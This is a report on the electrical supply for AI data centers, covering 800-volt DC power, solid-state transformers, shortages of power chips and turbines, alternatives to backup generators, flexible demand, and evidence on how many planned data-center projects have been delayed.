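The main reason for moving from 54 to 800 volts is to reduce the current inside the rack. A one-megawatt rack would draw about 18,500 amperes at 54 volts but only 1,250 at 800. Today's racks can still run on 54 volts. *800 VDC Architecture*, an NVIDIA white paper by Huntington and Tu, gives a limit of 330 kilowatts per rack for the newest design and 570 for the one after it.

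NVIDIA also says that a wire of a given thickness carries 157 percent more power at 800 volts DC than at 415 volts AC. Simple arithmetic gives a gain of 67 percent, because each ampere per conductor delivers 400 watts in a two-wire 800-volt circuit and about 240 watts in a three-phase 415-volt circuit. Either way, the higher voltage saves copper cable, which is much easier to get than a transformer.

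NVIDIA plans to introduce its 800-volt DC system in stages, and the first stage saves the least equipment. It uses a power rack, which NVIDIA scheduled for production in the third quarter of 2026, that stands beside the computing racks and converts ordinary AC to 800 volts DC. Another power supply in the computing rack then lowers this to 54 volts, which adds a conversion. This stage shortens the power chain only if batteries in the power rack replace the central uninterruptible power supply (UPS).

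| Design | Conversions from medium voltage to chip | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional AC | Transformer, UPS (two), rack supply, two converters on the tray | 6 |
| Power rack with a central UPS | Transformer, UPS (two), power rack, 54-volt supply, two converters on the tray | 7 |
| Power rack with its own batteries | Transformer, power rack, 54-volt supply, two converters on the tray | 5 |
| Power block with an ordinary transformer | Transformer, rectifier, two converters near the chip | 4 |
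| Direct conversion | Solid-state transformer, two converters near the chip | 3 |

According to NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*, the power rack requires no changes to the building's electrical system. That makes it easy to install, but the building still needs the same transformers and switchgear. The next stage, a "power center" that supplies up to 2 MW to a row of racks, could arrive in the third quarter of 2027 and also takes its power from the building's existing AC system.

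The third stage is a block of about 4.8 MW that takes in medium-voltage power and supplies a whole section of a data hall. Early versions can use an ordinary transformer followed by a rectifier, which turns AC into DC. The example campus described earlier has 830 MW of computing load, so it would need 173 blocks, plus 44 spares at NVIDIA's ratio of one spare for every four blocks. The transformers in these 217 blocks, at about 5 MVA each, would total 1,085 MVA. Cooling and other AC equipment would need another 96 transformers of 2.5 MVA each.

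The campus would then have 313 distribution transformers instead of 560, but their total rating would fall only from 1,400 to about 1,325 MVA. Fewer, larger units could save a factory some labor and testing, but they wouldn't save much core steel.

Faults are also harder to interrupt with direct current. The arc in an AC breaker goes out when the current passes through zero, which direct current never does. Designers can use mechanical DC breakers, which can take about 20 milliseconds to cut the current, or semiconductor switches, which are much faster. Newkirk and colleagues divide their model data halls into DC sections of about 2 MW so that available breakers can handle a fault.

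Huntington and Tu stress that 800-volt DC will coexist with AC, which remains NVIDIA's default. The first large installation may be in China. Envision Energy says it has completed the first commercial deployment of an integrated 800-volt system at a data center in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, after tests that began in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China deploys 'world's first' 800-volt DC power system*. The campus may eventually reach 3 GW, but that is the plan for the site, not the amount now running on direct current.

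### Solid-state transformers

A solid-state transformer replaces most of the steel and copper in a conventional one with semiconductors. Gridtechpedia's *Solid State Transformers*, from the Idaho National Laboratory, describes how it switches the incoming current at high frequency and passes it through a small transformer. For a data center, the output side produces DC.

The high frequency is what makes the transformer small. The voltage across a winding is:

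V = 4.44 × f × N × B × A

Here f is the frequency, N the number of turns, B the peak strength of the magnetic field in the core and A the core's cross-section. If the voltage, turns and field stay the same, raising the frequency from 60 to 10,000 hertz lets the cross-section shrink to 1/167 of its original size. Real devices save less, because high-frequency cores can't carry as strong a field and the insulation and cooling still take up space. The devices need no grain-oriented electrical steel, because their cores are made of other materials.

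*Major Leap for Solid-State Transformers* (Patel, 2026) reports that the New York Power Authority and EPRI tested a one-megawatt solid-state transformer from North Carolina State University on a live distribution line in August 2026. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, puts its efficiency at about 98 percent, compared with 96 percent for a conventional transformer and rectifier. At the example campus, that difference would save about 18 MW, or half the output of one aeroderivative turbine, but the developer would still need the same number of large turbines.

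Gridtechpedia gives the technology its highest readiness rating, 9 out of 9, which is hard to reconcile with how little equipment is in service. Amperesand, a Singapore company, planned to deploy 30 MW of commercial systems in 2026, according to Transformer Magazine's *Amperesand secures $80 M for medium-voltage SST rollout*. Even if it installed them all, they would supply less than 4 percent of the example campus's computing load.

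Heron Power, a California startup run by the former Tesla executive Drew Baglino, has the most ambitious plans. It wants to make 40 GW of equipment a year, more than twice what Wood Mackenzie's forecast implies US hyperscalers will need in 2030. St. John, in *Heron Power raises $140M to modernize electrical transformers*, reports that full production should start in the second half of 2027, with hundreds of megawatts built by the end of that year. That would be enough for one gigawatt campus at most.

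Heron says it has 50 GW of orders from more than a dozen "prospective customers" who are working with it on the technical details. These are closer to expressions of interest than to the firm orders in a turbine maker's backlog. Crusoe, the developer of Abilene, is among the named customers, and the German power company RWE has agreed to a pilot, according to *US power conversion manufacturers in spotlight* (Colthorpe, 2026).

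The main technical dispute is over voltage. Huntington and Tu write that most commercial solid-state transformers accept about 15 kV, while many hyperscale campuses distribute power at 34.5 kV. They expect the next generation around 2029. Heron says its product already handles 34.5 kV. Siemens and the German company Reinhausen are developing a device for up to 36 kV, according to Evertiq's *Siemens, Reinhausen develop DC power solutions for AI data centers* (2026). TaiyangNews' *Enphase Develops AI Data Center SST* reports that the solar equipment maker Enphase plans to sell a 35 kV model in 2028.

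A campus could use 15 kV devices sooner if it distributed power at that voltage, but its cables would carry more than twice the current. It could also put another transformer in front of the devices, but that would undo much of the reduction in scarce equipment.

Customers are still testing these devices. Many cloud companies have started proof-of-concept work or pilots, according to an Infineon executive in China cited in *数据中心需求“三个月一变”，功率半导体成供配电核心* (郑, 2026), a Chinese news report. The open specification that NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft are developing for the devices had reached only version 0.3 in July 2026.

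If the technology works at scale, it could replace about 460 of the example campus's 560 distribution transformers. It would not replace the substation transformers or the generator step-up units, because no commercial version handles 345 kV at hundreds of megawatts. All About Industries' *The Faster-Available Alternative to the Traditional Line Transformer* also cautions that these devices do not automatically solve the transformer shortage.

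### A shortage of power chips

Solid-state transformers replace scarce steel with semiconductors that are also becoming scarce. Enphase's 1.25 MW unit contains 432 power modules, so supplying 830 MW would take about 287,000 modules.

Standard waits for some power devices rose from 180 to 270 days in 2026 (Liu, 2026, *AI server demand tightens power device supply*). Industry sources expect the shortage to last at least two years (Liu, 2026, *AI drives power semiconductors into at least a two-year shortage*). Large buyers are responding much as turbine buyers did. Infineon's leading customers have signed agreements to reserve its production for several years (Chen, 2026, *Infineon sees AI demand outpacing supply as customers lock in long-term capacity*).

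Nine months is still far shorter than the 128-week wait for a power transformer in 2025, though no shorter than the wait for most pad-mounts. Chip supply could also grow faster. Infineon opened a €5 billion factory in Dresden in July 2026, about three years after construction began, and has added €500 million of investment in AI capacity. Heron Power's own factory costs just over $100 million, according to the company's *Built for the grid ahead*, largely because assembling power electronics requires much less plant than making the chips.

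Ordinary AC data centers need many of the same chips for their UPS systems and rack power supplies, so staying with AC wouldn't protect a developer from a severe shortage.

### Batteries near the racks and fewer diesel generators

Batteries near the racks can replace the central UPS. In NVIDIA's first power rack, four battery units together supply 80 kilowatts for 60 seconds, which is long enough for most generators to start. A 330-kilowatt rack would need five of these four-unit sets to keep running at full load. Google has used rack batteries for years and reported in 2025 that it had installed more than 100 million lithium-ion cells in its data centers.

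Rack batteries also help with the rapid swings in power that AI training causes. Thousands of chips compute and exchange data in step, so a rack's demand can jump from 30 percent to 100 percent within milliseconds. NVIDIA uses capacitors for the fastest swings and proposes large batteries at the grid connection for slower ones. Each 18.3-kilowatt power supply in its new rack stores 1,200 joules, enough for:

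1,200 ÷ 18,300 = 0.066 seconds

Designing a data center without a UPS does little to help it open sooner, because UPS systems usually arrive within 30 to 40 weeks. Omitting the diesel generators can save more time, since large ones take about two years to arrive.

A training run can survive a power outage better than a bank or a hospital can. The software regularly saves the state of the model, so the operator loses only the work done since the last save and the time needed to restart. Services that answer users' requests are harder to interrupt, unless the operator can move them to another site.

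Microsoft has built a large AI campus near Atlanta on this principle. *Infinite scale* (2025), the company's account of the project, says the site's grid supply can provide 99.99 percent availability. Microsoft therefore left out on-site generation, UPS systems and duplicate power feeds for its AI chips.

At 99.99 percent availability, a facility is without power for about 53 minutes a year. With 100,000 H100 chips at $2.40 an hour each, it would lose about $210,000 of computing a year. Even if restarting made the loss ten times larger, it would be small next to the $66 million cost of backup generators for the facility's 131 MW, at an assumed $500 per kilowatt.

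The same choice at the example campus could remove most of its 410 diesel generators and 740 UPS units. Some would remain, because the operator still has to protect stored data, network equipment and the pumps that cool the chips. The design also needs a very reliable grid connection, which is itself scarce. A developer who has to build on a weak part of the grid would have to accept longer outages to use it.

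### Standard sizes and shared spares

Standard transformers let several campuses share their spares. Suppose a company has five campuses like the example, each with five main transformers, one of them a spare. If all the units match, the company could keep two shared spares instead of five and buy 22 transformers instead of 25.

This saving makes a transformer failure expensive. With three of its four transformers working, a campus could carry 900 MVA of its 1,053 MVA load and would have to cut demand by about 15 percent until a replacement arrived. At $2.40 per chip-hour, the lost computing time across the campus's 760,000 chips would cost about $190 million a month. A developer would take this risk only if extra transformers were unavailable, since three would cost about $18 million.

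NVIDIA standardizes on a smaller scale, with 4.8 MW blocks grouped into 20 MW units that a developer can repeat across a campus. Factories can assemble and test the blocks as prefabricated modules.

### Small generators in place of large turbines

Developers who can't get heavy-duty turbines are buying almost anything else that can produce tens of megawatts. Most of the alternatives are less efficient than a combined-cycle plant, but the extra fuel costs little compared with idle chips. In the table, the fuel cost assumes gas at $4 per million British thermal units:

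fuel cost per MWh = 3.412 × $4 ÷ efficiency

| Option | Size of one unit | Typical efficiency | Fuel per MWh | Delivery to a new buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty combined cycle | Hundreds of MW | 60% | $23 | About 2031 from GE Vernova |
| Aeroderivatives and converted aircraft engines | 30–50 MW | 40% | $34 | Varies widely; some new suppliers promised 2027 |
| Piston engines | 2–20 MW | 45% | $30 | Probably about two years for large engines |
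| Fuel cells | About 0.3 MW | 54% | $25 | As little as 90 days promised |
| Solar with batteries | Any size | No fuel | None | About two years to build |

For the 131 MW facility, a simple-cycle plant would use about $13 million more fuel a year than a combined-cycle plant if both ran continuously. At $2.40 per chip-hour, a month's delay costs more than ten times that extra yearly fuel cost.

**Aeroderivative and mobile turbines** shorten construction more than they shorten the wait for delivery. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years across turbine models. Companies that own mobile units can rent them out immediately, but only until all the existing units are in use.

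**Converted aircraft engines** let data centers avoid part of that queue. ProEnergy, a Missouri company, rebuilds the cores of engines from retired airliners into 48 MW generators. By late 2025 it had sold 21 of them, totaling about 1 GW, to two data-center projects. The supply of suitable old engines is limited, and airlines also want them for spare parts.

Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet, designed a new 42 MW turbine based on its aircraft engine. In December 2025 Crusoe ordered 29 of them, totaling 1.2 GW, for about $1.25 billion. That is roughly $1,000 per kilowatt, well above the $600 that Wood Mackenzie forecasts for turbines in 2027. Boom promised to deliver the first turbines in 2027, but it had never mass-produced a turbine, so that date is less certain than one from an established maker.

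**Piston engines** are reliable, start quickly and stay efficient below full power. In October 2025 the power company VoltaGrid announced 2.3 GW of gas engines for Oracle, in 92 packages of 25 MW. A campus that replaces turbines with engines still joins a long waiting list, because large gas engines need the same kinds of castings and crankshafts as backup diesels, which already take about two years to get.

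**Fuel cells** turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Bloom Energy, the main US supplier, promised in July 2025 to power an Oracle data center within 90 days. The units are small enough to mass-produce, and they make direct current, which suits an 800-volt data center. But a gigawatt takes about 3,000 units of 325 kilowatts each, and Bloom planned at the time to reach factory output of 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. The ceramic cells wear out after several years and contain scandium, which China placed under export licensing in 2025.

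Fuel cells are also expensive. In January 2026 the utility group AEP agreed to buy most of the 900 MW of fuel cells on which it held an option, for about $2.65 billion, or at least $2,900 per kilowatt. A fuel cell needs less additional equipment than a turbine, so the fairest comparison is with a complete combined-cycle plant, for which NextEra's chief executive quoted $2,400 per kilowatt.

**Solar with batteries** needs no turbine, and Newkirk and colleagues find that connecting everything with direct current cuts its lifetime energy cost by 18 percent. Land is the obstacle for large campuses. Matching a constant 1 GW load takes 4 GW of panels, which at a typical 5.5 acres per megawatt would cover 22,000 acres, or 34 square miles, before any extra panels for cloudy weeks. Developers can build smaller versions near cities or use solar to save fuel at a gas plant.

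Used equipment can supply the same kinds of projects. Redwood Materials, a battery recycler, built a solar microgrid in Nevada with old electric-vehicle batteries. The microgrid can deliver 12 MW and store 63 MWh, and it powers a small Crusoe data center with about 2,000 AI chips. Repair shops can also refurbish a conventional transformer by replacing damaged windings and keeping the core, which saves electrical steel but takes skilled winders away from building new units.

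The orders from Crusoe, Oracle's supplier and ProEnergy's customers total about 4.5 GW. At the growth rate Wood Mackenzie forecasts, US data centers would add more than that in three months. Small generators can therefore save many individual projects, but their makers would have to expand several times over to replace the large turbines that developers can't get.

### Memphis and Abilene

xAI's first data center in Memphis, Tennessee, is the best-known example of temporary power. The company installed 100,000 H100 chips in a former appliance factory and began running them in September 2024. At Newkirk's rate the chips needed about 131 MW, but the local utility could supply only about 50 MW at first. xAI brought in mobile gas turbines to cover the difference, along with Tesla batteries to smooth the swings in demand. A new substation raised the grid supply to 150 MW in May 2025.

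Without the turbines, roughly 60 percent of the chips would have had no power for eight months. At $2.40 per chip-hour, the lost computing time would have been worth between $800 million and $900 million. Nearly all developers would pay for mobile turbines to avoid a loss that large.

The turbines also caused a long dispute. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 of them in aerial images in spring 2025, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW, and argued that they were operating illegally without air permits. xAI relied on an exemption for temporary equipment. In July 2025 the county health department approved 15 permanent turbines totaling 247 MW. Another developer might obtain similar turbines and still not be allowed to run them, especially where air quality is already poor.

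At Abilene, on-site turbines will provide backup power instead of diesel generators. Matching the turbines' 360.5 MW would take about 131 diesel generators of 2.75 MW each. But the turbines can power only about a third of the gigawatt campus, so most of the chips would have to stop during a full grid outage, which is workable because training can pause.

The turbines also did nothing about Abilene's late substation transformers, because the campus depends on the grid for most of its power.

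### Cutting demand for a few hours a year

A data center that cuts its demand during the grid's few busiest hours can use existing power plants and lines for the rest of the year. Norris, Profeta and colleagues estimated how much demand the US grid could add this way in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). They examined hourly demand in 22 regions that account for 95 percent of the country's peak. In each region, they added a constant new load and cut it whenever total demand would have exceeded the region's existing seasonal peak. They then found the largest new load that could be added while keeping the cuts within a given annual limit.

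| Electricity the new load gives up each year | New load the grid could serve | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 2.1 hours |
| 1.0% | 126 GW | 2.5 hours |

The lowest limit equals about 22 hours a year at full load. Most cuts would be partial, so they would be spread over about 85 hours and would average roughly a quarter of the load. For the facility with 100,000 H100s, losing 22 full hours of computing would cost about $5 million a year, less than a one-day delay would.

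The 76 GW is close to the 86 GW that Wood Mackenzie expects US data centers to add from 2026 to 2030. But the study measures only whether a region has enough power in total. It leaves out limits on individual lines and substations, so a local transformer may be at capacity even when the region has spare power. The regions with the most spare power also aren't always where developers want to build.

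*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known field trial, in which software from the startup Emerald AI controlled 256 chips at an Oracle data center in Phoenix. The software cut the cluster's power use by 25 percent for three hours during a period of high demand by slowing or pausing less urgent jobs, while the more urgent jobs met their performance targets.

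A cluster of that size draws only about a quarter of a megawatt. The trial is good evidence that software can make the cuts, but weak evidence that paying customers at a gigawatt campus would accept them. In August 2025, Google signed commercial agreements with two utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce machine-learning work when the grid is under strain.

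Interest in these designs has since grown. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that developers are responding to shortages with flexibility and technologies they once considered too unwieldy. The flexibility rule that Liu and Mays modeled also follows a recent industry proposal.

Flexibility partly conflicts with reducing backup, because a campus without batteries or generators has to turn chips off when it stops drawing power from the grid. Batteries are a good compromise because most cuts in grid use last only two or three hours. They also spare neighbors the exhaust from hundreds of diesel engines.

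### What is available now

| Design | Running or shipping by the end of 2026 | Announced for later | Equipment it can avoid | What it needs instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800-volt DC | Power racks; Envision's system in China | Row-level systems in 2027 | Central UPS | Power chips and DC breakers |
| Solid-state transformers | Pilots and small commercial units | Heron in 2027, Enphase in 2028, NVIDIA's next generation around 2029 | Distribution transformers | Power chips |
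| No backup for training | Microsoft's Atlanta campus | | Diesel generators and UPS | A very reliable grid connection |
| Small generators | Memphis, Abilene and others | Boom's turbines from 2027 | Heavy-duty turbines | Castings, gas and air permits |
| Flexible demand | One small trial and Google's contracts | | New power plants and some grid upgrades | Batteries or idle chips |

For a campus due to open by 2028, the last three rows matter most. Solid-state transformers could begin to relieve the pad-mount shortage by about 2029 if Heron and its rivals stay on schedule, though new conventional factories may have eased it by then.

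These examples probably make the alternatives look easier than they are. Companies publicize projects that open quickly, and suppliers announce orders more readily than cancellations. Developers who couldn't find mobile turbines or get a permit rarely publish an account of it. The successful sites also had unusual advantages. xAI found an empty factory, and Microsoft chose its Atlanta site for its dependable grid supply.

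The longer record of solid-state transformers is discouraging. St. John reports that over the previous decade, companies that made power electronics for utility distribution grids closed or sold themselves to larger firms. Data center operators are better first customers than utilities were, because they need direct current anyway and can pay for speed. But most will want to see the devices run for a year or two before trusting a gigawatt campus to them, and they have to settle the electrical design of a campus due in 2030 by about 2028.

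## How much planned data-center capacity has been delivered on time

US developers switched on 8.5 GW of new data-center capacity in 2025, a third more than the 6.4 GW they added in 2024, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). Annual additions grew even though buyers were waiting more than two years for power transformers, but the shortage may have slowed that growth.

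### Capacity added each year

Trackers measure a data center's power in three ways. IT power is what the computing hardware needs, and facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses. Grid capacity is the most that the site's grid connection can deliver. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. The Abilene data center has 824 MW of IT power, which implies about 1,150 MW of facility power, and its two substations can supply 1,200 MW.

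Goldman Sachs estimates power demand by multiplying capacity by a 70 percent utilization rate, so its capacity figures probably refer to facility power. They cover all US data centers, not only those for AI. The worldwide figures below come from the research firm Sightline Climate, as reported in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

| Period | United States, all data centers | World, large new projects |
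|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| 2024 | 6.4 GW | No comparable figure |
| 2025 | 8.5 GW | Nearly 6 GW |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2.2 GW | No comparable figure |
| All of 2026, as scheduled | 13.6 GW | At least 16 GW |

The world total for 2025 is smaller than the US total, probably because Sightline tracks only data centers above 50 MW announced since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW of facility power, though some of those chips may not have been installed yet.

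Electricity use gives a rough check on the US figures. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) reports that data centers used about 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023, which works out to an average of about 20 GW. Goldman Sachs puts demand at 31 GW in 2025. At 70 percent utilization, that 11 GW increase would require about 16 GW of new capacity, close to the 14.9 GW that Goldman Sachs counts for 2024 and 2025 combined.

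### The largest AI sites

Epoch AI estimates the power of individual sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. It counts chips where it can and otherwise works from the cooling equipment visible on the roof. By its estimates, the largest operating site in September 2026 was xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 946 MW of IT power. The campus Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, overtook it in October with 1,037 MW, but Colossus 2 was the largest again by late November, with 1,246 MW. About 80 percent of such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the ranking of the two sites is less certain than their growth.

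Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) shows the campus growing from 398 MW in June 2025 to 626 MW that December and 910 MW in March 2026. Abilene grew from 206 MW to 824 MW between late December 2025 and early November 2026. These two campuses added about 1 GW of IT power in that period, or 1.4 GW of facility power. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

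Together, the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Their start dates are imprecise because Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, unless power or cooling equipment is visibly missing. Epoch AI could easily miss a transformer delay of a month.

### The claim that half of US data centers are delayed or canceled

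The claim goes back to Sightline's *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), published on February 24, 2026, which describes a database of 777 projects worldwide, totaling 190 GW. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. Only about 5 GW of that was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no visible progress, although a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

Judging from the previous year, when 26 percent of expected capacity slipped and another 10 percent of projects pushed back their dates, Wang estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the 16 GW would not open in 2026. Sightline Climate (2026) counts capacity as delayed if it is unlikely to come online before the end of the year, so a data center due in December 2026 that opens in January 2027 counts the same as one that opens in 2029.

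Sightline blamed power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition, but didn't report in its public summary how many projects each one affected. Sightline had found only nine cancellations, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*. Developers had not disclosed how a quarter of the projects due in 2026 would get their power, so an outsider couldn't tell whether a missing turbine or transformer was delaying them.

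If half of the 16 GW slipped, developers would still open 8 GW, a third more than Sightline counted in 2025, so the estimate did not imply a decline in construction.

The claim became stronger as it spread. On April 1 Bloomberg cited Sightline's figures for the United States, where about 12 GW was due in 2026 and roughly a third of that was under construction. Semafor summarized the article as saying that nearly half of the year's projects were expected to be delayed or canceled, and attributed this to a shortage of electrical equipment. The Tom's Hardware headline, *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*, presented the forecast as something that had already happened. In October ProLift, an equipment-moving company, described all 16 GW of the worldwide sample as American in *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026).

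Wood Mackenzie's finding that additions of data-center capacity halved in the last quarter of 2025 also caused confusion. CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) explains that these were additions to the list of planned projects. Developers had not halved the capacity they were switching on.

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that Sightline's figures greatly undercount construction and give too much weight to speculative projects. SemiAnalysis's satellite data show more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest hyperscalers alone. Over six months, the firm's forecast for North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1 percent for sites that hyperscalers own and by less than 5 percent for sites they rent.

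SemiAnalysis's criticism of the sample is convincing, although the company sells a competing database and a stable forecast can still be wrong. The developer CloudBurst announced a 1.2 GW campus in Texas but planned to open only 50 MW of it in 2026. Some trackers counted the whole campus as due that year, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. That mistake alone would add 1.15 GW, almost a tenth of the 12 GW in the US figure.

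Other estimates show widespread delays. The satellite-data company SynMax found signs of delays at 40 percent of AI construction sites and expected major projects to miss their dates by more than three months. The companies involved denied it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. A white paper described in Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) estimates that 35 to 50 percent of planned AI data centers are behind schedule and says many announcements exaggerate what developers will build. It warns that makers of transformers and electrical steel could end up with too much capacity if they trust those announcements.

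### The Goldman Sachs forecast

In May 2026 Goldman Sachs forecast that about 60 percent of the US capacity scheduled for the next year, and about 50 percent of that scheduled for the next two years, would open on time. The forecast uses records from the data firm Aterio on each facility's location, permits and construction. It is better evidence than Sightline's because Goldman Sachs can compare it with a longer record, in which about 72 percent of data centers due within four quarters opened on time.

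Historically, therefore, more than a quarter missed their dates. The forecast raises the late share by 12 percentage points, and only some of that increase can be due to equipment. Goldman Sachs calls supply-chain and labor shortages the most common causes of delay, but it doesn't separate transformers from other supplies. It also notes that developers often apply in several regions and build only at the best site, so some of the missing capacity was never going to be built.

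The 13.6 GW scheduled for 2026 may already include the discount for delays. Goldman Sachs presents 11.5 GW as its adjusted forecast for the last three quarters, but adding the 2.2 GW from the first quarter gives 13.7 GW, almost exactly the scheduled total. If 11.5 GW is instead the unadjusted schedule, 60 percent of it is 6.9 GW, which would bring the year's total to 9.1 GW. Additions in 2026 would exceed the 8.5 GW added in 2025 by about 7 percent in the lower case and 60 percent in the higher one.

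### Projects that were late and projects that were not

Few public accounts trace a delay to a particular piece of equipment. One of the best-documented cases is in New Jersey, where the developer DataOne is building a 300 MW campus for the cloud company Nebius. In March 2025 DataOne planned to finish the first 50 MW in four months and promised 100 MW by the end of the year. An executive later wrote that late deliveries from a few suppliers had extended the first phase to six months.

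Installing the equipment then took longer than expected. Satellite images from mid-December showed workers still installing chillers, which cool the building's water, and only about 25 MW was running. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the first 50 MW took 10 or 11 months. By that account, late deliveries explain two of the six or seven extra months. The executive did not say which equipment arrived late.

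Core Scientific planned to deliver 250 MW to the cloud company CoreWeave by the end of 2025 across several sites, including Denton, Texas. Images of Denton from late October showed several buildings without chillers. The company had reported permitting problems, bad weather and a redesign for NVIDIA's new chips. Knuhtsen and colleagues also suspect, without confirmation, that a transformer exploded. Even if one did, that would be an equipment failure rather than a late delivery, although a shortage makes a failed transformer harder to replace.

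Oracle's New Mexico campus for OpenAI shows how a turbine shortage can complicate permitting. The plans for one of its two gas plants called for 34 turbines of two models, depending on which the developer could buy. The state questioned whether the plants could stay below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for much stricter permits. It calculated that they could emit up to 521 and 388 tons.

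The developer withdrew both applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, but the site still needed a gas pipeline. State officials refused to let it cross public land, and federal regulators opened a full review. Oracle said in June that it would deliver the first capacity in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power until 2029, while Epoch AI projects the whole campus will be complete in 2028. The turbine shortage made planning harder, but permits and the pipeline caused the main delay.

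| Project | Planned date | What happened | Main known causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, New Jersey | 100 MW by end of 2025 | About 25 MW in mid-December | Late deliveries and slow installation |
| Core Scientific, Denton | Its share of 250 MW across several sites by end of 2025 | Buildings incomplete in late October | Permits, redesign and weather; possibly a transformer failure |
| Oracle, New Mexico | First half of 2027 | Outside estimates of 2028 or 2029 | Air permits and gas pipeline |
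| Abilene, buildings 3 and 4 | March 2026 | About two months late or more | Not established |
| Abilene, building 1 | September 2025 | Opened in September 2025 | On time |

The first building at Abilene opened on schedule. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe finished the first two buildings 12 months after starting on the structures, faster than any others Cleanview has measured. An existing 200 MW substation helped, since it could, in Epoch AI's judgment, power both buildings before the larger one was ready.

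The next two buildings were due in March 2026 and looked complete late that month. Crusoe had finished the on-site gas plant in January. The builder, Mortenson, says the whole large substation started operating in March, although Epoch AI first describes it as looking complete in late July. Epoch AI estimates that the two buildings began operating in late May, but Cleanview reported in June that they were still offline. If Mortenson's date is right, the power equipment was in place by the end of March, and chip installation or testing more likely caused the last months of delay.

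xAI's Colossus 2 reached about the size Epoch AI had forecast. In November 2025, Epoch expected it to have computing power equal to 1.4 million H100 chips in 2026, and it now estimates 1.475 million. Knuhtsen and colleagues think xAI probably used transformers and breakers from the Chinese maker Sieyuan. The August 2026 order on foreign grid equipment could make it harder for later projects to use such equipment.

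### Why causes are hard to separate

Suppose a developer plans to open a data center in month 24. The transformer is ready in month 27, the air permit arrives in month 28 and the cooling system works in month 29, so the data center opens five months late. Getting the transformer on time would not have helped, because the cooling system would still not have worked until month 29. Fixing only the cooling delay would have saved one month, because the project would still have had to wait for the permit. All three delays would have to be fixed to save the full five months.

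If a data center's transformer arrives late and its cooling system arrives even later, the developer would name both when asked to list every late item, but only the cooling system when asked which item came last. Neither answer shows how much sooner data centers would open if transformers were plentiful.

One delay can also cause another. A contractor who knows the transformer will be three months late has little reason to pay overtime to finish the cooling system, so the transformer may be the real cause of both delays.

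Several common obstacles would remain if every factory had spare transformers:

- **Grid connections.** Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas. Some of that time goes to studies and new lines.
- **Local opposition.** At least 12 states had bills to pause data-center construction by April 2026. Most of the affected areas had few active projects, but the New Mexico campus drew about 7,155 public comments, one reason the state postponed its decision.
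- **Finance.** OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand Abilene after long negotiations over financing and the timing of utility power, according to ProLift. Microsoft later agreed to take the capacity, so the cancellation did not necessarily reduce what Crusoe will build.
- **Speculation.** The Texas grid operator was reviewing requests for more than 410 GW from large customers in April 2026, nearly five times the state's record demand. SemiAnalysis considers 311 GW of proposed data-center demand there unlikely to materialize.

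Speculative projects rarely tell us anything about equipment. Most have not ordered any, so canceling them does not free a factory slot.

### Actual additions against earlier forecasts

US data-center growth has so far been near the top of the range in a major 2024 forecast. Shehabi and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that data centers would use 6.7 to 12 percent of US electricity in 2028, up from 4.4 percent in 2023. If that share grew at a constant rate, it would have been 5.2 to 6.6 percent in 2025. Goldman Sachs' estimate of 31 GW implies about 270 terawatt-hours over the year, or roughly 6.5 percent of US electricity. The comparison is approximate because Goldman Sachs assumed the utilization rate instead of measuring it.

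Some forecasts from 2025 were more pessimistic. The investment firm Wedbush estimated that customers or developers might pause or cancel 10 to 15 percent of major AI data-center projects because of turmoil in global trade, according to Keegan, in *Goldman Sachs*. Sightline counted nine cancellations by early 2026, about 1 percent of the projects it tracked, but that count excludes pauses. Keegan also reports that Goldman Sachs expected data-center demand to peak in 2025. That forecast probably referred to occupancy, which can fall while developers keep adding capacity.

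Forecasts for individual sites were too optimistic. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* predicted when five campuses would pass 1 GW of facility power. The outcomes below use Epoch AI's later estimates. Where these give only IT power, it is multiplied by 1.2 to 1.4 to estimate facility power.

| Campus | Forecast date for 1 GW | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
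| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Passed by September 2026 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | 0.76–0.89 GW in late November |
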